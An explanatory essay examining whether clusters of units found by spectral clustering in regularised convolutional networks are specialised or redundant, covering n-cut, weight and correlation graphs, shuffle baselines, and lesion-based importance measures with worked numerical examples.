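# Do clusters of neurons in regularised convolutional networks show specialisation or redundancy?

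## The question and the concepts it needs

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes such as cars, birds and ships. It consists of many small processing elements, called units, and training determines what each unit responds to. To study how such a network is organised, some researchers use a clustering algorithm to group units that connect strongly or respond similarly, then test what the groups do. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reports that these groups are unusually often important, meaning that removing one reduces the network's accuracy more than removing a random group of the same size. He also finds that a single image can often excite a whole group more strongly than it could a random group.

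Results like these have two possible explanations, and the figures don't show which is right. In an invented example, the algorithm returns eight of the 64 channels, or pattern detectors, in one layer. All eight respond strongly to photographs of cars and weakly to everything else. Removing them lowers the network's accuracy from 90% to 84%, while removing eight random channels from the same layer lowers it only to 88%. The eight might be a working part of the network, in which one channel detects tyres, another windscreens, another door panels and so on, and they respond alike because cars have all of these. Or all eight might detect tyres.

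Anyone who wants to understand a network by its parts needs to know whether a cluster of neurons is specialised or redundant. A specialised cluster shows how the network computes a result from simpler ones, while a redundant cluster shows only copies of the same detector. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, so nobody can examine them unit by unit, and a method that mistook redundant clusters for specialised ones would give a false picture of how the computation is divided.

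### Layers, channels and lesions

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At every position it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column. The sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column. It is 0 over an evenly bright patch, because the weights cancel, and −3 over a patch that is bright only in its left column. This filter therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called a channel.

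Most networks of this type then pass each number through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The edge filter's 3 stays 3, and its −3 becomes 0. The output is called the activation.

Later layers do the same with the channels of the layer before them. Each filter has a two-dimensional slice of weights for every incoming channel and sums the results across channels, so a channel that responds to curved edges can contribute to one that responds to tyres. The last few layers are usually fully connected, meaning each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the preceding layer. A "unit" is either one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer.

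Lesioning a unit means switching it off in a trained network. Filan does this by setting all weights into and out of the unit to zero, then measuring accuracy again on test images. He lesions chosen groups of units in this way, and much of his evidence comes from VGG-type networks with 13 convolutional layers, which he trained on CIFAR-10. This standard image collection has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour, 32×32 pixels in size and divided into ten classes (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*).

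### Dropout and weight decay as procedures

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm runs the network on a batch of images, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. A network with enough weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones. This is called overfitting, and regularisation is the general name for methods of reducing it.

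One such measure is a training penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with some property the designer wants to keep small. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared weights:

total loss = error on the images + λ · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts. Filan's CIFAR-10 networks use λ = 0.0005, so two weights of 3 and −1 add 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005 to the loss. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size at each step, hence the name "weight decay". A weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty.

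Dropout acts on the units themselves. In the version that Hinton and colleagues introduced, training omits each hidden unit with a probability of one half, with a new random draw each time an image is presented. In a layer of eight units, one image might pass through units 1, 2, 5 and 8 and the next through 2, 3, 4 and 7. There are 2⁸ = 256 such subsets, and all of them share the same weights. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe this as sampling from an exponential number of "thinned" networks. At test time every unit is present, twice as many as in a typical training step, so Hinton and colleagues halve the outgoing weights to compensate. The dropout rate can differ from one half, and in Filan's VGG networks it varies by layer.

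The stated purpose of dropout was to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with certain other units. Because any of a unit's neighbours may be switched off for the next training image, its usefulness cannot depend on particular neighbours being active.

Dropout and lesions both switch units off, and Filan sometimes writes of "dropping out" a group when he means lesioning it. But dropout switches off random units during training, which affects what the units learn. A lesion is made after training, switches off units that the experimenter has chosen, and leaves all the other weights unchanged.

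### Specialisation and redundancy

A group of units is specialised if it performs a sub-task that other units do not. A unit is redundant if the information it carries can be recovered from other units.

Exact copies are the simplest case of redundancy, but a unit can also be redundant without copying another. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a unit redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. Suppose that over three images unit A has activations 1, 0 and 2, unit B has 0, 3 and 1, and unit C has 2, 3 and 5. C resembles neither A nor B, but it equals 2A + B on every image, so a network that kept A and B could reconstruct it. A network that kept B and C could likewise reconstruct A, so Casper and colleagues count redundancy over a whole layer. The number of non-redundant units is the rank of the layer's table of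 activations, which is two in this three-unit example.

People often set the two words against each other, as if a group had to be one or the other. But specialisation compares a group with the rest of the network, whereas redundancy compares units with units, and those units may all lie inside the group. Invented groups of eight channels illustrate all four combinations:

| The eight channels | Specialised as a group? | Redundant inside? | Lesion of one | Lesion of all eight |
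|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different car parts, which no other channel detects | Yes | No | The network loses one car part | The network loses most of its evidence for cars |
| Eight tyre detectors, with none elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Almost no effect | The network can no longer detect tyres |
| Eight tyre detectors, with many more elsewhere in the layer | No | Yes | Almost no effect | Little effect, if the next layer tolerates a weaker signal |
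| Fur, sky, tyres, beaks and four other unrelated features, one channel each | No | No | The network loses one feature | Accuracy falls across many classes |

At least two of these occur in real networks. As an example of specialisation without redundancy, Filan cites a car detector that Cammarata and colleagues found in an image classifier. This channel adds up the outputs of a window detector, a car-body detector and a wheel detector. All three help to detect cars, and presumably none could replace another.

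The best evidence for redundancy without specialisation comes from Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They took a wide convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 units in its last hidden layer, and silenced all but a random subset of those units without retraining. About 100 units were enough to keep accuracy on the training images close to 100%. A linear map could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from a subset of that size, and the small remaining errors behaved like independent noise. No random group of 100 is therefore specialised, because the layer could be divided into about five such groups, each able to do the same work. A random group of 250 would also be redundant internally, since either half could replace the other. Doimo and colleagues saw this only in networks that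 were trained with weight decay and fitted their training images without error, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports the same two conditions. However, these subsets were random and came only from the last hidden layer, and a clustering algorithm might pick out quite different groups.

A group stays specialised if its units have copies inside the group, but copies outside it normally destroy the specialisation because they can do the same work. This holds only if the rest of the network also uses the copies' output. Casper and colleagues construct a network in which every unit of a layer has an exact duplicate whose outgoing weights are zero. Judged by their activity, the originals and the duplicates are equally redundant, yet lesioning the duplicates changes nothing, while lesioning the originals removes the layer's entire contribution.

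The same authors therefore distinguish redundancy from prunability. A unit is prunable if removing it changes the network's output little, and a unit can be either redundant or prunable without being the other. Their example of a redundant unit that is not prunable involves two copies with large outgoing weights of opposite sign. If both copies have activation 3 and their weights are 50.5 and −49.5, together they contribute 3 × (50.5 − 49.5) = 3. Removing the second raises the contribution to 151.5. An experimenter who lesioned that unit would see great damage and might conclude that it did something unique, although an exact copy of it remained. Trained networks need not contain pairs this extreme, but the example shows that damage after a lesion cannot by itself rule out redundancy.

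### Local specialisation and its two proxies

Filan studied groups of units with Shlomi Hod, Stephen Casper, Cody Wild and Andrew Critch. They look for local specialisation, which a network has to the extent that its parts can be described abstractly as performing comprehensible sub-tasks that serve the overall task. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues on the same project, also requires the parts to be distinct and highly connected internally.

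Clustering a network's weights finds groups of units with strong internal connections, but these groups may not have specialised functions. Béna and Goodman, in *dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modularity is enough to guarantee functional specialisation and found that in general it is not, except at extreme levels. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* instead looks for functional modules by searching for clusters of units that function similarly. This approach would group eight copies of the same tyre detector into one module, so a module found this way may consist of redundant units.

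To judge directly whether a group performs a comprehensible sub-task, a person would have to look at every group, and Filan wanted a test that runs automatically. He starts from an idealised modular network that meets three conditions:

1. The network cannot do its overall task well if any one of the sub-tasks goes undone.
2. Only one subset of units carries out any given sub-task.
3. No subset carries out more than one sub-task.

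If a sub-task is necessary and only one subset does it, then removing that subset must harm performance. This gives the first proxy, importance. If a subset does only one sub-task, and units are feature detectors, as researchers commonly assume, then all of its units should respond strongly to inputs that contain the features relevant to that sub-task. This gives the second proxy, coherence.

Groups in the ideal network would be important and coherent, which is why these properties serve as proxies, but a group can have both without belonging to anything like that network. Filan grants that he has no assurance that the proxies reliably track specialisation a human could understand. He recommends using them to find groups that deserve a closer look.

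Redundancy is a harder problem than that caveat suggests, because the three conditions do not exclude it. If the network needs to detect tyres, and the eight tyre detectors are the only neurons that do so and do nothing else, then all three conditions hold and the group should score well on both proxies. The second condition forbids copies in another subset, but none of the three restricts what happens within a subset. The eight copies therefore count as locally specialised under the definition, even though they have no internal division of labour.

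Filan and his collaborators raised this worry themselves. They write that clustering will probably put redundant units together, and that such a group would be coherent and perhaps important, but "arguably less interesting" than a group whose sub-task has parts. The worry applies with some force to their CIFAR-10 networks, which they trained with both dropout and weight decay, because they hold that dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several units. They give two arguments in reply, one from a comparison of clustering methods and one from networks trained without either regulariser. They conclude only that redundancy is "not the sole driver" of their results, which would still be true if redundancy accounted for most of them.

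## How units are grouped into clusters

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) group units by turning a trained network into a graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines, and running a standard clustering algorithm on it. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) add a second kind of graph and use the resulting groups in their tests of importance and coherence. Whether several copies of a feature end up in one group depends on what information about the network the graph keeps, and the graph built from weights keeps rather little.

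### From a network to a graph

Each unit is a point in the graph, and each connection between two units is a line, called an edge. The clustering algorithm requires edge values that are zero or positive, so in a fully connected layer each edge is given the absolute value of the connection's weight. For example, weights of 0.8 and −0.8 both give an edge value of 0.8.

A slice of filter weights connects each pair of channels in neighbouring convolutional layers. Filan and colleagues reduce this slice to one number by adding the absolute values of its weights, which gives its L1 norm. The vertical edge filter described earlier has three weights of −1, three of 0 and three of 1, so its L1 norm is 6. For convolutional networks, the graph includes only the channels of the hidden convolutional layers.

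Many networks also apply batch normalisation between layers, which divides a channel's output by its typical spread σ and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. A channel with large weights can therefore still have a weak effect on the next layer. To correct for this, Hod and colleagues multiply the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. With σ = 2 and γ = 0.5, an edge weight of 6 shrinks to about 1.5.

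Hod and colleagues' second graph, unlike this one, requires images, because its edges depend on how similarly two units respond to them. They run the network on a validation set, compute the Spearman correlation between each pair of units' activations and square it. Spearman correlation compares rankings. If one unit has activations 1, 2 and 10 on three images and another has 3, 4 and 5, the images rank in the same order for both, so the correlation is 1 even though the relationship isn't linear. Squaring removes the sign, so correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both give an edge weight of 0.81.

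Hod and colleagues use the activations from before the ReLU because they expect the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is absent. Each channel produces a grid of activations for every image, which they first reduce to its L1 norm.

The weight graph has edges only between units in adjacent layers, whereas the correlation graph is denser and can join two units in the same layer.

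### The normalised cut

A good clustering puts strongly connected units together and leaves only weak edges between clusters. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a clustering does this. For clusters X₁ to X_k, Hod and colleagues define it as

n-cut = ½ · [W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)]

Here W(X) is the total weight of the edges leaving cluster X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the degrees of the units in X, where a unit's degree is the total weight of its edges. Edges inside the cluster therefore count twice in the volume, once for each unit they connect.

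In a constructed example, a network has two inputs, A and B, and four hidden units. Units h1 and h2 connect to A with weight 1, units h3 and h4 connect to B with weight 1, and every other connection between an input and a hidden unit has weight 0.1. The natural clusters are {A, h1, h2} and {B, h3, h4}. Four edges of weight 0.1 run between them, so W is 0.4 for both. A has degree 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2, and h1 and h2 each have degree 1.1, so the first cluster has a volume of 4.4. The second has the same volume by symmetry. The n-cut is ½ × (0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4) ≈ 0.09.

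A poor division has a much higher n-cut. With the clusters {A, h1, h3} and {B, h2, h4}, two of the strong edges cross the boundary, which raises W to 2.2 and the n-cut to 0.5.

Filan and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, so the same example would give 0.18. Dividing their version by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of it, which is 9% here. The measured n-cuts below all use their version.

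### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible for graphs of this size, so both papers use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. The algorithm first gives each unit a few real numbers instead of assigning it to one cluster, and chooses them so that strongly connected units get similar numbers.

These numbers come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − E. E is the table of edge weights, and D has the units' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every unit i has a number fᵢ, the Laplacian gives the sum of (edge weight) × (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all connected pairs. Dividing each row of L by the unit's degree gives the normalised Laplacian. Its eigenvectors are lists of numbers, one per unit, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When an eigenvalue is small, units joined by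 strong edges have similar numbers in its eigenvector.

The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of clusters the researcher wants. In the example, k is 2. The first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0 and gives every unit the value 1. The second has an eigenvalue of about 0.18 and gives +1 to A, h1 and h2 and −1 to B, h3 and h4. Each unit's two values are its coordinates in a plane, either (1, 1) or (1, −1).

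The last step, k-means, sorts these points into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The two groups are obvious in this example, but in a real network the groups are not obvious, and the result can depend on where the centres start. Filan and colleagues normally ran k-means from ten random starts, but used 100 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the clusterings of those networks were less stable.

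Hod and colleagues set k to 16 for their smaller networks, including the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, and to 32 for ImageNet networks. A cluster can span several layers, and layers at different depths tend to represent different things, so they split each cluster by layer into subclusters. They also tried clustering one layer at a time, using the connections between that layer and its neighbours. To make the two methods comparable, they gave each layer as many clusters as the network-wide method had found there. They applied both methods to both kinds of graph, which produced four clusterings of every network.

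When clusters are split by layer, the units in each subcluster have no direct connections with one another, because the weight graph's edges run only between layers. The units are grouped together because they connect to the same units in neighbouring layers, but units that are copies of one another also share these connections.

### Copies and different filters in the same graph

Suppose that A and B in the worked example are channels, and that h1 detects vertical edges in A. Its filter slice over A has three weights of −1/6 and three of 1/6, so its L1 norm is 1, as the example requires. h2 could be an exact copy of h1, or it could detect horizontal edges, with weights of −1/6 in the top row and 1/6 in the bottom row of its slice over A. That slice has an L1 norm of 1 in both cases, and the small slices over B can also have equal norms.

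Every edge is the same in both versions, so the degrees, eigenvectors, clusters and n-cut of 0.09 are also the same. But h2 is redundant in the first version, while in the second it carries information about the image that h1 doesn't. The L1 norm discards the signs and spatial pattern of the weights, which can't be recovered from the graph. A low n-cut is therefore compatible with either explanation of a cluster.

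The weight graph also doesn't guarantee that copies end up in the same cluster. Two channels with identical incoming weights respond identically, but the algorithm may separate them if they feed mostly into different groups of later channels.

The correlation graph directly connects two exact copies of a unit with an edge of the maximum weight, 1, because they rank all images in the same order. Their edges to all other units are also identical. Hod and colleagues therefore consider clusters based on activations more likely to pick up redundancy than clusters based on weights.

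Still, two filters can share a strong edge in this graph without being copies. A tyre detector and a windscreen detector may correlate strongly because photographs of cars usually contain both. The L1 norm can also link filters that detect opposite patterns, because it ignores the sign of their activations. If two filters have the same weights and bias (the constant added to the sum) but with every sign reversed, their activations have opposite signs and equal absolute values. The graph edge between them is then 1, although after the ReLU one passes on dark-to-bright transitions in the image and the other bright-to-dark ones.

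The correlation graph can also miss redundancy that involves more than two units. In the earlier three-image example, the third unit's activation was always twice the first unit's plus the second's, but its Spearman correlation with each of them is only 0.5, which gives an edge weight of 0.25. The first two units have a correlation of −0.5, so the edge between them also has a weight of 0.25, even though neither can replace the other.

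### How the regularisers affect the n-cut

Some networks divide more easily than others just because many of their weights are near zero. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with shuffled versions of itself. They randomly rearrange the weights within each layer of a fully connected network, or the edges between channels in a convolutional network. Shuffling keeps the edge strengths but removes the arrangement that training produced, so if a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference comes from that arrangement.

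*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the two 2021 papers supersede, reports that dropout made networks easier to divide into clusters. The initial expectation was the opposite, because a unit that may lose any of its inputs should spread its weight over many units in the preceding layer, some of which would presumably lie in other clusters.

These experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the networks were pruned by training them further while gradually setting 90% of their weights to zero. With k = 4, dropout lowered the average n-cut from 2.00 to 1.84 on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 1.88 to 1.73 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and from 2.06 to 1.84 on a shrunken, greyscale version of CIFAR-10. The n-cuts of the shuffled networks stayed close to 2.0 throughout, so the distribution of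 weights cannot account for the drop. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten networks with dropout had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles, compared with only one of the ten without dropout.

The effect was consistent but not large. With four clusters, an n-cut of 1.84 means that, on average, 46% of a cluster's edge weight leads out of it. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

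Redundancy could explain why the expectation failed. If dropout leads a network to keep several copies of a feature, and the copies lie in one cluster, a later unit can spread its weight over them without connecting to any other cluster. But a network with well-separated specialised groups would also have a low n-cut, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

Filan and colleagues extended the comparison to L2 and L1 regularisation, using twelve clusters, five networks per condition and 50 shuffles of each network. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to push many weights to zero. Each cell below gives the average n-cut of the trained networks, the average n-cut of their shuffles and, in brackets, how many of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

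| Regulariser | Fully connected, MNIST, unpruned | Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | VGG, CIFAR-10, unpruned | VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.02 / 10.17 (5) | 8.88 / 9.18 (5) | 8.19 / 3.82 (0) | 8.13 / 3.60 (0) |
| Dropout | 9.97 / 10.30 (5) | 8.35 / 9.25 (5) | 8.84 / 8.28 (0) | 6.34 / 7.98 (5) |
| L1 | 9.06 / 6.50 (0) | 10.06 / 2.72 (0) | 5.29 / 2.07 (0) | 4.70 / 0.74 (0) |
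| L2 | 9.64 / 9.39 (1) | 8.34 / 8.60 (3) | 8.55 / 2.10 (0) | 8.70 / 1.73 (0) |
| Dropout and L2 | not tested | not tested | 8.36 / 8.25 (1) | 6.14 / 7.99 (4) |

In the fully connected networks, the average gap between trained and shuffled networks after pruning was again larger with dropout (0.90) than without a regulariser (0.30). Pruned networks with and without dropout gave a similar pattern with four, seven or ten clusters, but with two clusters none of them beat all its shuffles.

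L1 and L2 had irregular effects. Unpruned fully connected networks trained with L1 had a lower n-cut than those trained without a regulariser, but shuffling their weights lowered it much further. This may be because L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, and scattering the large ones breaks the graph into small pieces that are easy to separate.

L2 even had opposite effects in different architectures. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST without pruning, it lowered the n-cut to 8.05, compared with 10.25 for the shuffles, and all five networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffles. None of the small networks trained on MNIST without a regulariser or with dropout did. After pruning, the L2 networks had an n-cut of 10.75, above the shuffles' 9.76.

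Some fully connected networks trained with L2 had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. Filan and colleagues judged that these values misrepresented most of the network and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. The L2 figures for fully connected networks therefore leave out runs with n-cuts near zero.

The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 had reliably lower n-cuts than their shuffles only when training combined dropout with pruning, but Hod and colleagues trained theirs with dropout and weight decay and no pruning. The nearest match to their recipe in the table has an n-cut of 8.36, slightly worse than the 8.25 of its shuffles. The nearest match to the unregularised VGGs they use for comparison has 8.19, against 3.82 for its shuffles. In both conditions, the weight graph appears to divide no more cleanly than a random arrangement of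 the same weights would. The algorithm still returns clusters, because it always returns as many as the researcher asks for. If these clusters turn out to be important or coherent, an unusually clean division of the network is unlikely to be the reason.

ImageNet networks gave more uniform results. Filan and colleagues tested six pretrained networks, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. Some of the differences were tiny. VGG-16 scored 7.80 against 8.21 for its shuffles, but ResNet-50 scored 4.13 against 4.19. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from its architecture, which was designed with modules. Because the study used only one pretrained copy of each network, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any regulariser.

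### Why a low n-cut is not evidence of function

The n-cut can change even when the network's behaviour stays the same. In another constructed network, input A feeds only h1, input B feeds only h2, and both hidden units feed both outputs, P and Q. All weights are 1. With the clusters {A, h1, P} and {B, h2, Q}, the edges between clusters have a total weight of 2 and each cluster has a volume of 6, so the n-cut (including the factor of ½) is 0.33.

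Multiplying the weights into h1 and h2 by 10 and dividing the weights out of them by 10 leaves P and Q unchanged for every image, because a ReLU with ten times the input gives ten times the output. But the total weight of the crossing edges falls to 0.2, each cluster's volume becomes 20.4, and the n-cut falls to about 0.01. By this measure the network is over thirty times more cleanly divided, although each output still depends equally on both hidden units.

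A network trained with a penalty that rewards clusterability can satisfy the penalty just by rescaling its weights, so Filan and colleagues reset the scale of every hidden neuron's incoming weights after each training step. Ordinary training doesn't reward a low n-cut, but weight decay affects scale. For a single ReLU unit, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so weight decay pushes units towards that balance. Some of the differences in n-cut between regularisers may therefore reflect scale rather than how functions are divided among units. Shuffling doesn't fully correct for this, because it mixes the weights of units with different scales.

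A network can also become clusterable when its task contains no comprehensible sub-tasks. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The ten networks without dropout memorised every label, and after pruning their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles. Each of the ten was more clusterable than its shuffles, and they were about as clusterable as the networks trained on real digits, which scored 8.88 against 9.18. Random pixels have no strokes or tyres to detect, so the clusters in these networks cannot be performing the kind of sub-task that local specialisation requires.

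When the researchers trained networks on 60,000 random images, the networks failed to memorise them, and their n-cut was no lower than that of their shuffled versions. Clusterability therefore seems to occur when networks fit their training images, whether or not those images contain any structure. In his thesis, Filan grants that clusterability alone has no demonstrated functional relevance, and he uses lesions and optimised images to look for such relevance.

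## Importance: what removing a cluster shows

To measure importance, the first of the two proxies for local specialisation, Hod and colleagues lesion one subcluster at a time and record how far the network's accuracy on the test images falls:

importance = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy of the lesioned network

The correlation graph comes from a separate set of images, so a subcluster can't score well just because the clustering and the test share data.

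Removing any group of units may do some damage, so the score means little without a comparison. For each subcluster, Hod and colleagues draw 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and lesion those too. They leave out subclusters that contain only one unit or the whole layer. The eight car channels in the earlier example have an importance of 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for a random group.

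Accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes. If a lesion lowers the network's confidence in "car" from 99% to 60% and no other class overtakes it, the measured importance is zero. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) contains a likely example. It describes a network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock face. Two of the network's clusters consist of four "fine tuning" neurons each, and deleting either cluster hardly changes accuracy. These neurons presumably refine the network's output, but their measured importance would be close to zero.

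*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used an earlier, stricter version of the lesion test. A subcluster counted as important only if removing it did more damage than removing any of 100 random groups, if its removal lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if it made up at least 5% of its layer. The paper applied this test to a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout and pruning, then divided into ten clusters. Removing many of the subclusters did more damage than removing any of the random groups but lowered accuracy by less than one point. Many others were too small to count, and only some met all three conditions. The test used by Hod and colleagues has no minimum drop in accuracy, so a subcluster whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.3 points ranks first if removing each of its random groups lowers it by 0.2.

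### The Fisher statistic

A subcluster and its 19 random groups can be ranked by importance, which gives the subcluster one of 20 possible places. Hod and colleagues turn these places into percentiles, with 0.025 for first place, 0.075 for second and so on down to 0.975 for last. Even a random group would come first one time in 20, so a single subcluster can never provide strong evidence. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles p₁ to pₙ of all n subclusters in a network:

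Fisher statistic = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)

If the clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 places would be equally likely. The expected statistic would then be the average of −ln p over the 20 places, which is (3.69 + 2.59 + 2.08 + … + 0.08 + 0.03)/20 = 0.98. With an unlimited number of random groups, it would be exactly 1.

The highest possible value is 3.69, reached when every subcluster comes first. The logarithm gives high places much more influence than low ones. Moving one subcluster from second place to first adds 1.10 to the sum, while moving one from last place to second last adds only 0.05. The statistic would be roughly 1.5 if a fifth of the subclusters always came first and the rest ranked at random.

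Hod and colleagues also calculate a p value for each network, which is the probability of a statistic at least this high if the clusters were no better than random groups. They multiply the statistic by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The more subclusters a network has, the less the statistic has to exceed 0.98 to yield a low p value. The calculation assumes that the subclusters' ranks are independent, which is doubtful for groups that divide up the same layer.

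For the smaller networks, Hod and colleagues train five copies, average the five p values and then correct the average, because an average of five random p values is rarely far from 0.5. Five p values of 0.25 would each be unremarkable, but combined they give a p value of about 0.025, which is the cut-off for significance they use after allowing for the number of tests they run.

### The effect measure

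Ranks don't measure the amount of damage, so Hod and colleagues report a second summary. If x is the importance of a subcluster and m is the mean importance of its random groups, they calculate 2x/(x + m) and average the results over all subclusters. The car channels, with x = 6 and m = 2, score 12/8 = 1.5. The score is 1 when removing a subcluster does as much damage as removing its random groups does on average, 0 when it does no damage, and close to 2 when x is much larger than m. The ratio x/m would be undefined when removing the random groups does no damage. Removing units occasionally improves accuracy, in which case Hod and colleagues set x to 0.

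Near 1, the effect measure changes half as fast as the ratio, so a value of 1.05 means that removing the cluster does about 10% more damage than removing a random group.

The two summaries can give opposite results. Suppose that half of a network's subclusters rank first and the other half rank last. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 ≈ 1.86, far above 0.98. Suppose also that the subclusters in first place do twice as much damage as the average random group and the others do none. The subclusters' average importance is then the same as that of the random groups. But the two halves score 4/3 and 0, so the effect measure is 0.67, which seems to show that clusters matter less than random groups.

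The effect measure is low here because its formula is concave, so the curve flattens as x grows. Raising x from m to 2m adds 0.33 to a subcluster's score, while lowering it from m to 0 subtracts 1. Variation among subclusters therefore lowers the effect measure even if the average damage stays the same. A value above 1 still shows that the average ratio x/m is above 1, but a value below 1 doesn't show that the average ratio is below 1.

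A few disastrous random lesions can also make the two summaries diverge. Suppose that removing any one of 18 random groups lowers accuracy by one point, and removing the 19th lowers it by 40, perhaps because it contains a unit that everything else depends on. The mean drop is then about 3.05. A subcluster whose removal lowers accuracy by two points ranks second out of 20, but its effect score is only 4/5.05 ≈ 0.79.

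Hod and colleagues regard a high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure as a positive result, because it means the clustering has found some groups that are unusually important, even though the typical group isn't. That is reasonable if the aim is to choose groups to examine more closely, but the result is much weaker evidence that the network as a whole consists of specialised parts.

### How copies and parts respond to a lesion

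Neither summary explains why a subcluster is important. In a constructed example, a layer has 12 channels in three clusters of four, and each cluster serves one sub-task. A lesion removes either one cluster or a random choice from the 495 possible groups of four channels. For simplicity, the damage is the number of sub-tasks the network loses instead of the fall in accuracy.

If the four channels of a cluster are copies and a single surviving copy is enough, a random lesion destroys a sub-task only when it hits all four. Only three of the 495 groups are whole clusters, so the average random lesion destroys 3/495 ≈ 0.006 sub-tasks. Lesioning a cluster always destroys one, so the effect measure is 2/(1 + 0.006) ≈ 1.99, almost the maximum.

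If the contributions add up, so that each channel accounts for a quarter of its sub-task, any four channels together account for the equivalent of one sub-task, whether or not they come from the same cluster. The effect measure is therefore 1.

If each channel does a different part of a sub-task, and the sub-task fails if any one of them is removed, a random lesion is far more harmful than a cluster lesion. A random lesion leaves a given cluster untouched in only 70 of the 495 cases, so it damages 3 × 425/495 ≈ 2.58 sub-tasks on average, while a cluster lesion damages only one. The effect measure falls to 2/(1 + 2.58) ≈ 0.56, and each cluster normally ranks last among its random groups.

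So the cluster with a strict division of labour gets the worst score, and the cluster of copies gets the best. Two intermediate cases fill the gap:

| When the network loses a sub-task | Sub-tasks lost in an average random lesion | Sub-tasks lost in a cluster lesion | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When any one of its four channels is missing | 2.58 | 1 | 0.56 |
| When any two are missing | 1.22 | 1 | 0.90 |
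| Gradually, a quarter per missing channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| When any three are missing | 0.20 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Only when all four are missing | 0.006 | 1 | 1.99 |

A high effect measure doesn't prove that a cluster contains copies. A network might detect tyres, windscreens, doors and headlights in four different channels and recognise a car from any two of them. It would then fail only when three were missing, which gives an effect measure of 1.67 even though no channel copies another. A cluster of copies can also score only 1, if the next layer adds up their outputs and accuracy falls in proportion to the lost signal. The comparison with random groups measures how much loss a cluster can tolerate before its function fails, and this tolerance can have sources other than copies.

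Copies can even make every cluster look unimportant. Suppose the 12 channels are now four copies each of a tyre, a windscreen and a beak detector, and one surviving copy of each is still enough. The first cluster holds two tyre and two windscreen detectors, the second two tyre and two beak detectors, and the third two windscreen and two beak detectors. Lesioning any one cluster leaves at least two copies of each detector, so all three clusters have an importance and an effect measure of zero. Lesioning any two together removes all four copies of one detector, which destroys that sub-task. Clustering by weights can split copies across clusters in this way.

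*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) predicts the same pattern in the roundworm *C. elegans*, with some pairs of neurons essential for controlling the muscles although neither neuron is essential alone. It also predicts that removing certain pairs of individually essential neurons together reduces control by less than the sum of their separate effects, because both neurons act on the same muscle cells. Lesioning one group at a time cannot reveal either kind of relationship.

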